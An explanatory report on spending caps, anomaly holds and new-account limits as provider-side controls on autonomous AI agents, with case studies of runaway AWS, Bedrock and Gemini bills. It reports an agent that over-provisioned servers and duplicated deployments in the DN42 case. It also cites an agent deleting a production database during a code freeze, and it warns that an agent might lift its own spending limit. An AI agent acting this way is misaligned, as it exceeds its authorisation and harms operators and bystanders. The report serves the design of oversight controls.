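# Provider defaults as a safety layer for autonomous AI agents: spending caps, holds and new-account limits

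## What provider defaults are and why agents raise the question

A provider default is the setting a company applies to customers who don't choose one. Providers here are companies that sell cloud computing, payment services or access to an API (an interface through which one program uses another company's service). One default is how much a customer can spend before the service stops. This spending limit matters more now that the spender is often an AI agent, which may run overnight with nobody watching. Some agents have run up large bills or destroyed data before their owners noticed. Some developers therefore want providers to limit every customer from the start and let customers lift the limit themselves. Others think customers are responsible for setting their own limits.

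### How an agent comes to spend money

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as an AI system that can make a plan and act on it in open-ended settings, for instance by phoning someone or shopping online. This report is about agents that do this over many steps, with little or no human review of each step. They work through tools, which are functions they can call, and credentials, which are keys, tokens or roles that let the holder act on an account.

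*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of public tool servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads are a loose proxy for use, since Stein could not observe whether anyone used a tool after downloading it, but the direction seems clear enough.

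An agent can spend through at least three kinds of access. A cloud account lets it rent servers and storage, an API key lets it buy a language model's output one call at a time, and a payment token lets it charge purchases to somebody's card or balance. Cloud and API services mostly bill by use, so the agent never goes through a checkout that shows a total. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, compares its pricing to water and electricity billing. It measures use, calculates the charges and by default charges the card on file. Anthropic sells its Claude models through AWS in much the same way. According to AWS's *Billing* page for that service, Anthropic prices the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and meters them hourly, and the customer pays by monthly invoice afterwards.

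Agents are difficult customers because nobody knows in advance what a job will cost. *AI companies and usage-based billing*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, gives the example of a user whose request for a researched report sets off dozens or hundreds of model calls. A prompt of 200 tokens may produce 50 tokens or several thousand. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs agents, treats a spending ceiling fixed before the run as a commercial necessity for this reason.

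Sajjad Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's wider set of 110 entries, which includes missing features and feature requests. In a retry loop, an agent keeps repeating a failed step, and whoever runs it pays a few cents per attempt until somebody notices. Khan chose projects partly because they had such complaints, so the catalogue is evidence that overruns recur but doesn't measure how common they are. The recorded sums are modest, and one loss of about $2,150 dominates the total. Cloud accounts and stolen keys have produced much bigger bills.

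### Caps, holds and low starting limits

A hard cap is a spending limit that stops further paid use when the customer reaches it. An alert is only a message that spending has passed a threshold, and it doesn't stop further use. AWS sends an alert about actual costs only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold, so a customer who misses it gets no reminder. Its alerts about forecast costs need roughly five weeks of usage data, which a new account does not have.

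An anomaly hold pauses unusual activity until a person confirms it. It depends on anomaly detection, software that compares a customer's current spending or activity with their usual pattern and flags large departures. Banks already freeze accounts on this basis, and Stripe similarly recommends that AI services track how fast each customer uses the service, pause the outliers automatically and queue them for human review. The customer doesn't have to guess the right budget for a hold to work, but the software needs a usual pattern for comparison, which a week-old account doesn't have.

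A new-account limit covers that case more crudely. It is a low ceiling on spending or resources that rises as the account gets older and builds a payment history. It will frustrate some honest newcomers. Any legitimate activity that a limit or hold stops is a false positive.

Providers can make each of these opt-in, so that the limit applies only if the customer turns it on, or opt-out, so that it applies unless the customer turns it off. The software may be identical, but an opt-in cap does nothing for customers who never open the billing page, and they presumably need it most.

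### Billing lag

A limit that counts dollars needs cost data, and cost data arrives late. Billing lag is the time between the use of a service and the appearance of its cost in the data that budgets and alerts read. It builds up over four steps:

1. The service records a usage event, for example that an agent started a server or that a model returned 3,000 tokens.
2. The billing system matches the event to an account, removes duplicates, adds up the units and applies the customer's price.
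3. The resulting charge enters the billing record, which holds the running total for the month.
4. A budget check compares that total with the threshold, and only then sends a message or stops anything.

At AWS, most of the delay comes before the last step. According to *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data*, AWS refreshes its cost data at least once a day, and both its budget tool and its anomaly detection use that data. AWS updates budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that they may pass a threshold before it sends any notice.

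Overrun is the spending that builds up between the moment a customer reaches a limit and the moment the limit takes effect. It is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. An agent that spends $200 an hour reaches a $100 budget in half an hour. If the limit takes effect ten hours later, the bill is $2,100, of which $2,000 is overrun. The same delay was tolerable when mistakes were more like a person forgetting to switch off a small server, which at ten cents an hour would overrun by a dollar.

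The record of the action itself arrives much faster. CloudTrail, which logs activity in an AWS account, delivers an entry about five minutes after the call on average, though AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* says this time is not guaranteed. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* therefore recommends that teams watch for the launch of large servers instead of waiting for the cost to appear. In one case it describes, an agent was set to scan the hobbyist network DN42, and the operator learned of the spending from a card charge a day later. Log entries don't include prices, so a control built on them has to estimate what each action will cost or forbid the expensive ones.

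The length of the lag is partly a design choice. According to Stripe's *How usage-based billing works*, one of its billing systems adds up usage only at invoice time, so customers can overspend prepaid credit mid-cycle, while another draws down the credit as use occurs. A provider can also reserve the expected cost before an action runs and settle the difference afterwards, much as a hotel pre-authorises a card. Reservation has drawbacks, though. Khan tested a simple estimator that set aside four to six times what calls cost; a more exact method came close to the true figure but added roughly one to two seconds per call. Without reservation, even an instant counter can stop only the calls after the one that exceeds the budget, a limitation that *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes in its own scheme for bounding agents. Exceeding the budget by one call is still usually a far smaller problem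 than overspending for half a day.

### Willison's proposal

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) argued in October that services that charge by use should have a hard monthly spending cap switched on by default. Once spending reached the cap, the service would stop and return errors. He considered an email warning insufficient because a program could keep spending for hours after a midnight alert while the user slept. Coding agents make this urgent because they let people with little experience deploy things that cost money.

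Customers could remove the cap through a prominent checkbox. Willison drafted the wording, in which the customer accepts that the application will keep running past the budget and that "I will be responsible for subsequent charges". He describes running without a cap as opt-in, so the cap would be on by default. The wording also seems to imply that a customer who leaves the box unchecked does not owe charges beyond the cap, which would substantially change who pays for overruns.

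The post gives no figure for the cap, although a default needs one, and a cap low enough to protect a student would quickly shut down a busy shop. Willison addresses the objection that businesses dislike outages, but offers no data to show that most businesses and individuals would, as he expects, prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. AWS and Google Cloud had each launched a spending cap in the preceding months, but customers had to set it themselves.

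### The case for leaving limits to customers

The opposing view is that customers should choose their own limits and be responsible for them, because only they know which systems must stay up almost no matter what it costs. A provider can see that an account's spending has tripled since yesterday, but it often cannot tell whether the cause is a runaway loop, a thief or the customer's best day of sales ever. Customers also already have the tools to limit spending. InfoQ concludes that two recent incidents would have ended as blocked requests if the account holders had used controls that have existed for years, such as narrowly scoped credentials and rules against expensive servers.

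An outage can also harm a business more than a large bill would. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023), a post on a cloud computing blog, calls an account-wide spending limit a "non-starter" for a business because a shutdown would lose it users and reputation on top of the money already lost to the mistake. A provider can forgive a charge weeks later, but it can't restore the sales lost during an outage. Pausing a service can also be more disruptive than the word suggests. When the optional limit at AWS pauses a rented server that is driving up costs, AWS saves copies of the disks, terminates the server and releases its fixed internet address, so the customer has to launch a new server from the copies. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that users who hit a usage limit before finishing a task have wasted the tokens already used on it.

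The bill can also be wrong. In July 2026, a pricing error at AWS produced inflated cost estimates. In *AWS*, Hacker News user nprateem reported an estimate of $1.7 billion on an account that normally costs under $5. A small healthcare software company with a usual bill of about $2 received an alert for $23,067, according to nocode.tech's *No-Code IRL*. These alerts were alarming but mostly harmless, whereas a hard cap based on the same figures would have cut off working systems for customers who had done nothing unusual.

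These are strong reasons against a cap that nobody can remove. They are weaker reasons against a default cap, since a company with a live shop can turn it off on its first day. But a company that never noticed the setting would first learn of the cap when its site went down. Last Week in AWS's *AWS Has a Moral Responsibility To Fix the Free Tier* agrees that shutting down a company's production systems during a surge in business would be "ludicrous", and suggests that AWS avoid this by asking customers, when they open an account, whether they want a cap. That seems sensible for people who know what they are building, but a hobbyist's answer would be out of date if the project later became a business.

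### Providers as a point of control

The idea of placing controls with the provider comes more from research on AI governance than from arguments about bills. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies renting out computing power could serve regulators as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. As enforcers, they might restrict a suspicious workload while they investigate, as a bank flags a transaction for review. The proposal was aimed at the few firms that build the most advanced models and was meant to spare small customers, whereas a default spending cap falls largely on small customers. Chan and colleagues, whose work is closer to the present case, distinguish changes to the agent itself from infrastructure outside it, and compare the two to driver training and traffic lights. This infrastructure includes oversight layers, which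 detect when an agent's action needs outside intervention and let someone reject it. They doubt that the market will supply enough of these layers, because a company may hesitate to help users limit activity that earns it money. They also warn of moral hazard, since users would have less reason to watch their agents if mistakes became easy to undo. A cap that always limits the loss could plausibly have the same effect.

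### Questions for each case

Whether a particular limit deserves to be a default depends on evidence about five things.

1. Does the limit act in time? A cap that takes effect after most of the money has gone is close to an alert.
2. Whom does it stop wrongly? False positives may be rare and still serious, if they fall on services that other people rely on.
3. Who pays for the overrun? A provider that absorbs it has a reason to shorten the billing lag, and one that passes it on has much less.
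4. Does the default stay in place? Customers may remove it at the first inconvenience, and providers may raise it or drop it.
5. Does spending track the harm that matters? In July 2025 an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze that it had acknowledged, one of two such incidents that *Bounded Loops* recounts. Deleting a database costs next to nothing, so a spending cap would have had nothing to react to.

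## An agent's $6,531 AWS bill in one day

In May 2026 an AI agent ran up an AWS bill of $6,531.30 in about a day while preparing to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. The account holder had deliberately given the agent access, so the case shows what default limits could do about an agent's mistakes rather than theft. The main source is a blog post by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026), *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, published on 13 May.

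### From the request to the card charge

DN42's participants link their machines over VPNs (private connections across the public internet) and practise using the technology that runs the internet's backbone. On 9 May, an account called JertLinc3522 opened a request on DN42's registry site. The writer introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join and index the network. It asked an administrator to write its registration files because its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared repositories. Its deadline was the following week, when the user's AWS key would expire.

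The participants closed the request and pointed the agent to the registration guide. When it replied that it couldn't write code without its user's explicit permission, they told it to ask. The restriction looks odd in hindsight, since the agent needed permission to write a few registration files but could rent large servers without asking anybody. The key's expiry date was not much protection either. InfoQ recommends short-lived credentials for agents, but a key that lasts a week doesn't expire soon enough to stop a mistake that takes a day. Expiry also blocks only new requests, so servers already running keep costing money.

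According to InfoQ, the agent decided that the job required five m8g.12xlarge servers. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand, to scan "at 20 Gbps [gigabits per second] with redundancy and fail-over capacity". AWS lists this server type with 48 virtual processors, 192 GiB of memory and 22.5 Gbps of network bandwidth, so five of them could carry 112.5 Gbps, more than five times the agent's target. Community estimates suggested that a $5-a-month virtual server could do the whole job.

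The agent had described its setup in a CloudFormation template, a file from which AWS builds a set of resources called a stack. It then made things much worse by applying the template repeatedly, which created duplicate stacks.

DN42's participants had meanwhile started playing with the agent. Lan Tian's post has sections on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic and on tarpits, which are traps that keep an automated visitor busy with useless material. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and learned of the spending from the card charge. They asked DN42's participants for donations and argued that they deserved a refund because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894, or 29% of the original. The operator concluded that they needed a better agent next time. DN42 banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people can participate.

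Most of this comes from one participant's account. Lan Tian edited the chat logs for formatting and relevance, and filed the post under "Fun". The sums come from the operator, who used a pseudonym, and InfoQ cites no confirmation from AWS. The server details match AWS's specifications, but anyone could have looked those up. The word "bankrupted" in the title seems to be a joke, since InfoQ reports a large bill and a discount but no bankruptcy. The story is plausible and fairly detailed, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

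### Where the money went

The five servers the agent planned were a small part of the cost. RunsOn's *m8g EC2 instance family*, a price listing, gives $2.154 an hour for one m8g.12xlarge in AWS's Northern Virginia region. That is a later listing, but the price seems to have been the same in spring. Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* shows $8.617 an hour on 17 April for a server four times the size, which works out at the same rate. One day of the original plan therefore costs:

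- 5 servers × 24 hours × $2.154 = $258.48
- $6,531.30 − $258.48 = $6,272.82 left to explain

The planned servers account for about 4% of the bill. InfoQ doesn't name the region, but even at São Paulo prices, the highest RunsOn lists, five servers would have cost $411.96 for the day, or about 6%. The remaining 94% to 96% came from the duplicate stacks and from other charges, such as load balancers and data traffic.

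It is hard to say how much each contributed. If the whole bill came from servers, about 126 of them, or 25 copies of the stack, would have had to run for the full 24 hours. Copies launched later would have run for less time, so it would have taken more of them, perhaps around 50 if the agent launched them evenly through the day. A program stuck in a loop could launch that many.

Traffic could also explain much of the bill, because AWS charges for data that leaves its network for the internet. At an assumed price of ten cents a gigabyte, $6,273 would pay for about 63,000 gigabytes, which a 20 Gbps connection can send in seven hours. InfoQ emphasises the repeated deployments and doesn't break down the bill. If traffic was a large part of the bill, DN42's participants may have caused some of the cost deliberately. Strangers who can talk to an agent can try to make it spend its owner's money,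 possibly while the owner is asleep.

### What each default would have done

As far as InfoQ reports, none of the four limits below was in place on the operator's account. The table estimates when each would have taken effect. The estimate for the hard cap assumes a $100 limit and a ten-hour delay in cost data.

| Default | When it acts | Needs billing data? | Spending by then |
|---|---|---|---|
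| Block on large server types | At the first launch request | No | Nothing for servers |
| Monthly hard cap of $100 | 10 to 13 hours after the start | Yes | About $1,900 to $2,800 |
| Alert on large launches | About five minutes after the first launch | No | Under $1 for servers, but the alert stops nothing |
| Hold on duplicated deployments | At the second use of the template | No | One stack, at $10.77 an hour for its servers |

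Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whose analysis InfoQ reports, recommends service control policies, which are rules an organisation imposes on the AWS accounts beneath its main one. These rules can block any request for an expensive type of server. Schmidt argues that limiting an agent to small servers limits the damage it can do.

That seems right only if something also limits the number of servers. AWS charges almost the same per processor at every size in this family. RunsOn lists the one-processor version at $0.0449 an hour in Northern Virginia, so 48 of them cost $2.155 an hour, a tenth of a cent more than one m8g.12xlarge. An agent that couldn't get five large servers might well ask for 240 small ones. A limit on the total number of processors would work better. With a limit of eight, these servers would have cost about $9 a day however many times the agent applied its template, plus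 charges for load balancers and traffic.

Some new customers need large servers on their first day, and a ceiling would block them until it was raised. That seems a minor inconvenience if the provider responds quickly to requests to raise it. The alternative is to expect a hobbyist to set up an organisation, a second account and a policy before trying out an agent, which this operator was unlikely to do.

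Customers would also need to be able to raise the ceiling without giving their agents the same ability. The operator had given this agent full access to AWS. If a credential with full access can remove a limit, an agent that hits the limit may remove it and carry on. Caps and holds have the same problem.

The savings from a $100 monthly hard cap would have depended almost entirely on billing lag. Spread evenly over 24 hours, $6,531.30 is $272 an hour, so the account would have passed $100 after 22 minutes. With a ten-hour lag, the cap would have taken effect at about $2,800. If spending instead rose steadily as the copies piled up, the account would have passed $100 after three hours and reached about $1,900 when the cap took effect. If the cost data had arrived a full day late, the cap would not have reduced the bill.

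Even the better of these results roughly equals what the operator owed after AWS's discount, so a late cap would have helped mainly if AWS had also agreed not to charge for the overrun. An instant cap would have stopped the agent at around $100. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect and former AWS employee quoted by InfoQ, considers AWS's budget controls inefficient because of the delay and wants billing to be at least close to real time.

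The same cap would also have tripped during AWS's pricing error of July 2026, even for the customer described in *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion* (Toohey, 2026), whose only resource was a storage bucket untouched since 2023.

Log entries for new servers usually arrive within minutes, so an alert on launches could have gone out when the first five servers would have cost about 90 cents. InfoQ recommends alerts on RunInstances, the call that starts servers, and CreateStack, the call that builds a stack from a template. The CreateStack alert would have sent a message for each new copy of the stack, and a few dozen messages are harder to overlook than one.

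But alerts only help if somebody reads them. If one had arrived at the start of an eight-hour sleep, about $2,200 in charges would have built up by morning at the average rate. Alerts also need clear wording. A person who hands a job to an agent because they don't know how to do it may not know what an m8g.12xlarge is. AWS knows the list price at launch, so it could say that the new servers cost $10.77 an hour, or about $7,900 a month if they keep running. Even a complete beginner would understand that message, and it requires no billing data.

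If the repeated template caused most of the cost, a hold on duplicated deployments would have limited it. AWS would have paused the second copy until the operator confirmed it, leaving one stack whose servers cost at most $258.48 for the day. That is still far too much for a job that might fit on a $5-a-month machine, but many people could absorb the loss.

The existing controls that InfoQ describes don't include such a hold, so AWS would probably have to build it. The hold would also often affect honest customers, since software teams routinely use one template for a test system and a live one, or deploy it in several regions. AWS could reduce these false positives by holding only the third large copy within an hour, or only copies on accounts with little history. A hold that looks for exact copies would also miss the new version if an agent changed a few lines after a refusal and tried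 again.

Of the four, a limit on processors looks best for this incident. It takes effect before any money is spent, doesn't rely on anyone being awake, and would have limited both the original mistake and most of the repetition. It would help least if the bill was mainly for traffic, in which case a fast, hard spending cap would work better.

### The risk to DN42's volunteers

The scan could also have disrupted DN42 for other people. A port scan sends messages to many addresses to find out which services answer. DN42's participants generally tolerate these scans, and Lan Tian explains that whoever runs one customarily announces it on the mailing list first, lets others opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate. Most of the network's nodes run on small virtual servers, according to InfoQ. A scan at 20 Gbps could have swamped them and the links between them.

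A spending limit is poor protection against this kind of harm. The five planned servers cost $10.77 for their first hour, which is within almost any budget, and at the planned rate they could have sent 9,000 gigabytes in that time. The data charges might have triggered an instant cap within minutes, but one that relied on delayed billing data would have acted long after the flood. An eight-processor limit would have helped somewhat, because smaller servers come with less bandwidth. By RunsOn's figures, eight processors' worth of these servers can sustain roughly 4 Gbps, with higher peaks. This is a fifth of the rate the agent planned, but possibly still too much for a volunteer's cheapest machine.

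InfoQ reports no damage to DN42. The network's admission process probably helped, since newcomers have to register and find participants willing to connect to them. This meant people were looking at the agent's request before it could reach their machines. About two months earlier, another agent had submitted a correct registration, but its network never connected to anyone.

### A $14,000 bill from stolen keys

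The limits that suit the DN42 case would have done little in the other incident InfoQ describes. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in one day. Attackers had extracted long-lived access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for renting language models. They didn't need to launch any servers, so neither a ceiling on processors nor a hold on duplicated templates would have applied. An alert would have had to be triggered by InvokeModel, the call that runs a model. According to one practitioner InfoQ cites, budget-based controls can take hours to act, and at Claude's prices the entire $14,000 could have been spent in that time.

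The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot meant to use Haiku, one of the cheaper Claude models, at an expected cost of under $100. Its keys gave full access to Bedrock. AWS required customers to switch on access to models until 2025, when it made every model available by default. InfoQ recommends that customers restrict each credential to the models their application calls. With that restriction, the thieves could still have run up charges on Haiku, but not on the more expensive models.

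## Cost anomaly detection and a $30,000 Bedrock bill

The agency's bill went from about $15 a month to $14,000 in a day, the kind of jump that anomaly detection is meant to catch. Since 2023, AWS has switched on its free detector, Cost Anomaly Detection, by default for many new customers. But it only sends alerts, often a day or more after the spending starts, and until August 2026 it did not monitor Claude models on Bedrock. One customer affected by this gap received a bill of about $30,000.

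### How AWS's detector works

The detector uses machine learning to estimate a customer's normal spending. According to AWS, the estimate allows for weekly and monthly cycles and for natural growth, so a shop that is busy every Saturday shouldn't get an alert each week. Since November 2025, the detector has compared the latest 24 hours of spending with equivalent periods on earlier days (AWS, 2025). It used to compare an unfinished calendar day with totals for whole days, which delayed detection.

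AWS Cost Anomaly Detection runs about three times a day, after AWS has processed its billing data. Because of billing lag, it can take up to 24 hours to detect an anomaly. It also needs ten days of spending data on a service before it can detect anomalies there.

AWS sets up the detector automatically for customers who began using Cost Explorer, its tool for viewing costs, on or after 27 March 2023. Earlier users must create a monitor themselves, and the automatic setup leaves out member accounts of a larger organisation. The default monitor tracks each AWS service separately. It triggers an alert only if spending exceeds the expected amount by at least $100 and by more than 40%. Customers can change both thresholds or delete the monitor.

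For large customers, the percentage threshold determines whether AWS sends an email. A company that normally spends $1,000 a day on a service could spend an extra $390 a day without getting one. Anomalies below the threshold still appear in the AWS console, but someone has to check for them there.

The default alert is a daily email to the account's root address listing the ten largest anomalies, which AWS compiles at midnight UTC from the previous day's detections. Customers can get immediate alerts instead if they first set up a notification channel. The default setup doesn't pause or block spending, and customers who want an alert to stop something have to build that themselves.

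### A loop that costs $20 an hour

Suppose a customer steadily spends $2 a day on a service. At 14:00 UTC on Monday, their agent gets stuck in a loop that costs $20 an hour on the same service. The table is based on the default settings and an assumed detection delay of a full 24 hours.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Cost of the loop so far |
|---|---|---|
| Loop starts | Monday 14:00 | $0 |
| Extra spending reaches $100 | Monday 19:00 | $100 |
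| AWS detects the anomaly | Tuesday 19:00 | $580 |
| AWS compiles the daily email | Wednesday 00:00 | $680 |
| Customer reads the email | Wednesday 08:00 | $840 |

Some of this delay comes from the email's fixed schedule. If detection took only eight hours, AWS would find the anomaly by 03:00 on Tuesday, when the loop had cost $260. The email would still not go out until midnight that night, when the loop had cost $680. A loop costing $200 an hour would have reached $6,800 by then.

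AWS's *Introducing AI-Powered Cost Investigations For Cost Anomalies* describes a tool that searches the action logs after an alert and explains what caused the increase. In AWS's example, a manager opens an alert about database costs that began rising the day before. The tool traces them to a forgotten load test, and an engineer shuts it down about 20 minutes after the alert. At the rate in the example above, those 20 minutes would cost only $7, compared with $680 for the 34 hours before the email.

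The result is much worse if the customer has never used the service. The detector measures an anomaly as actual spending minus expected spending, and it can't calculate expected spending without any history. If AWS assumed zero, every ordinary trial of a new service would look like an anomaly. So the detector waits for ten days of data, during which a $20-an-hour loop costs $4,800. By then the loop is the only pattern in the data, so the detector may well treat it as normal. This gap matters more with agents because they can start using services that their owners have never used.

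A monitor on an account's total spending would have some history even when the service is new. AWS lets organisations create one, but the default setup doesn't include it. A total can also hide a jump in one service if spending on another falls.

### The $30,000 bill

The $30,000 case had a simpler cause, which Last Week in AWS explained in May 2026. AWS routed charges for Claude on Bedrock through AWS Marketplace, its store for other companies' products, and Cost Anomaly Detection didn't monitor Marketplace. The customer's Activate credits, which AWS gives to startups, also covered the charges for weeks, so the problem stayed hidden until the invoice arrived.

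Last Week in AWS remarks that this trap catches people who thought they were being careful, which seems fair. AWS describes the default monitor as covering all the AWS services a customer deploys, and most people would assume that includes Bedrock. A note in AWS's user guide did mention the exclusion and suggested a budget alert for these charges, but a customer who believes the monitor already covers them has little reason to look for it.

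On 19 August 2026, AWS (2026) announced that the detector now covers Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock, with no setup required. With that coverage, it would probably have caught a leak that lasted for weeks if the customer had at least ten days of ordinary use beforehand. It might still have missed overspending that started with the customer's first use of Claude.

### The $14,000 bill and two permissive defaults

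Better coverage would have helped the agency less, because thieves ran up its whole bill within a day. InfoQ reports that the agency learned of the spending from its card, and mentions no refund like the one the DN42 operator received. Tobias Schmidt, who described the case, said the default settings made it worse by giving the keys full access to Bedrock and making every model available automatically.

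AWS offers a ready-made permission policy that grants full access. According to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, AWS updated the policy on 7 October 2025 to allow access to all serverless models, which customers can call without renting a server.

On 15 October 2025, AWS stopped requiring customers to enable each Bedrock model before using it. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* presents the change as bringing Bedrock into line with other AWS services, where customers restrict access by writing policies. The change makes things easier for developers, but it also gives a customer who writes no policy the widest access, including to models that cost far more than the one they planned to use.

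Anthropic's models still require a form before first use, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). But customers complete it only once, and someone had presumably done so already, since the agency had built its chatbot for Haiku, an Anthropic model.

The old step might not have stopped the thieves. Customers could also enable models through an API call, which a key with full access to Bedrock may well have permitted. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, reported that AWS had just added five Bedrock calls to the actions it blocks on compromised keys, and that attackers had used all five. The current list contains five Bedrock calls, including the one that enabled models, so thieves seem to have been enabling models themselves a year before AWS did it for everyone. The keys' full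 access was probably the more damaging of the two defaults.

### Google's faster alerts

Google Cloud has cut the delay considerably for AI services. Its standard detector reports anomalies the next day. Its "early anomalies" feature, released in preview on 24 July 2026 according to the *Cloud Billing release notes*, uses near real-time cost estimates. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* gives an expected delay of 20 to 40 minutes from the time of use.

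Nambi (2026) explains in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that the software uses a project's history to estimate the normal daily cost of each service. When it finds an anomaly, it lists the three items contributing most to the increase. By default, Google emails billing administrators about every anomaly.

Google sets the threshold for early anomalies itself and doesn't give the figure in its documentation. If it were $100, as at AWS, the customer with the $20-an-hour loop would get an alert between 19:20 and 19:40 on Monday. The loop would have cost $107 to $113 by then, compared with $680 when AWS compiles its email. Google also calculates costs before subtracting promotional credits, so credits like those in the $30,000 case wouldn't mask a spike.

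The early alerts cover only a few services. Google's documentation lists the Gemini API and Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications, while Nambi's list also includes Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' code. An agent that rented ordinary servers, as in the DN42 case, would trigger only a next-day alert. A new project would also have no history to compare against. Like AWS's detector, Google's doesn't stop the spending, so customers who want it stopped have to set up a separate spending cap.

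### False alarms and the case for only alerting

AWS (2024) advertised "up to 30% faster" anomaly detection when it moved from daily checks to as many as three a day. DoiT, which sells cloud cost software, says it reports most anomalies in billing data within 12 hours after spending passes the threshold.

AWS said that its 2025 change would help reduce false positives, but no false-positive rate appears in that announcement, the AWS user guide or Google's documentation. AWS could probably calculate one, since customers can mark each anomaly as accurate or as "Not an issue".

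Some false alarms are unavoidable. DoiT describes a detector that predicts a range of normal values, and gives the example of a range that contains 90% of the values the model expects. The other 10% of normal readings fall outside it, perhaps half of them on the high side. A customer with ten services, each checked once a day, would then get a false flag for high spending about every other day. A wider range would produce fewer false flags but miss more real problems. Dollar thresholds remove many of the trivial flags.

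The risk of taking down a live service is a good reason for a detector to only send alerts, at least while nobody outside the companies knows how often the detector is wrong.

The AWS pricing error of July 2026 could have tripped spending caps by mistake, but it also shows the weakness of alerts. AWS's own cost alarms detected the fault within eight minutes, according to the company's status update, cited in *AWS's own alarms saw the problem coming, and still didn't stop it* (Heaton, 2026). The alarms didn't halt the billing process or alert AWS's engineers. AWS began investigating about four and a half hours later, after customers complained, and wrong estimates kept appearing for nearly 34 hours. Stopping the billing process automatically would have helped a lot.

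### A narrower automatic stop

A provider can stop a customer's spending without relying on billing data, which can be late or wrong, and without shutting down the whole account. Even *The Sky's the Limit*, which rejects account-wide spending limits for businesses, says limits on individual services might be very beneficial.

AWS already uses a narrow stop when it finds a customer's key in public, for example in a code repository. It attaches a quarantine policy to the key. The policy, which AWS last edited in March 2026, blocks dozens of actions, including launching servers and running Bedrock models, but doesn't stop servers that are already running. AWS says it restricts exposed keys instead of disabling them to avoid disrupting customers' production systems.

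This probably didn't help the agency because attackers took its keys from a server, and AWS may never have seen them in public. Action logs could provide another trigger. CloudTrail can already flag activity that differs significantly from an account's usual pattern, but customers have to turn this on, and it covers only calls that manage resources.

The table shows how much of the $14,000 the thieves would have spent before each kind of warning. One column spreads the spending evenly over 24 hours and the other over four hours. Both assume the software recognises the first calls as unusual, which is optimistic.

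| Source of the warning | Delay | Spent, if over 24 hours | Spent, if over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS action log | About 5 minutes | $49 | $292 |
| A detector as fast as Google's early anomalies | 20 to 40 minutes | $194 to $389 | $1,167 to $2,333 |
| AWS Cost Anomaly Detection | Up to 24 hours | Up to $14,000 | Up to $14,000 |

The speed of action logs is most valuable if it triggers a stop instead of an email.

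The existing quarantine policy may be too broad for this purpose. A chatbot makes a new model call for every message, so blocking those calls takes it offline even if its servers keep running. The policy also stops the key from reading stored files, which many applications do constantly. That disruption may be acceptable when a key is known to be public, but a false positive would seriously disrupt a legitimate application.

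AWS could instead block only the models a key has never used before, until the owner confirms the change. A Haiku chatbot would keep working while the key's first calls to a more expensive Claude model failed. Thieves who stuck to Haiku would get through, although their calls would cost less. The rule would also delay developers whenever they tried a new model, but for most of them the delay would be short and happen during testing.

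Customers can already build something similar. AWS re:Post's *how to enforce per user spending limits on amazon bedrock* describes how to block one person's access to Bedrock without affecting other users. One version uses exact costs from billing records, which are about an hour old. The other estimates costs from logs of model calls and reacts within seconds. A three-person agency that was only experimenting with a chatbot is unlikely to build either. AWS is better placed to do it, and could first test the rule on old logs to count how many legitimate customers it would have stopped.

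## Gemini API: a spending cap that every new account starts with

Since April 2026, Google has capped what customers can spend each month on the Gemini API, which lets other companies' programs use its Gemini models. A new paying account starts with a $250 cap, even if its owner never opens the billing page. Google raises the cap automatically as the customer pays more, and in at least one attack it reportedly did so while the attacker was still spending. Some customers with good payment records say that Google lowered their cap back to $250 and shut down their live services.

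### An $82,314 bill in two days

In February 2026, before the caps took effect, a software firm in Mexico with three developers received a Gemini bill for $82,314.44, when it normally spent $180 a month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, somebody using a stolen key generated images and text for 48 hours. One of the developers wrote on Reddit that the bill would bankrupt the firm. A Google representative cited Google's "shared responsibility" model, under which customers must protect their own keys. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reported on 5 March that Google had not reduced the bill.

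The developer thought Google should have frozen the service until someone reviewed the spike. Even a simple hold triggered by unusual spending would probably have caught it. The thief spent an average of $1,715 an hour over 48 hours. At that rate, the charges would have passed the firm's usual monthly bill in about six minutes.

Some of the keys behind such bills were never secret, because Google had for years told customers to put their Google Maps keys in public web pages. It later let the same keys call Gemini, a security researcher explains in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026). Rod Danan, who runs the interview-preparation company Prentus, had never had a Maps bill above $50 a month. In March, Google charged his card $10,138, almost entirely for video and image services he had never used.

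### How the caps work

Stephen and Babar (2026) announced the caps for Google on 16 March in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. The current figures come from Google's billing guide.

| Tier | Payments needed | Time since first payment | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None | None | Not applicable |
| Tier 1 | None, but the customer must link an active billing account | None | $250 |
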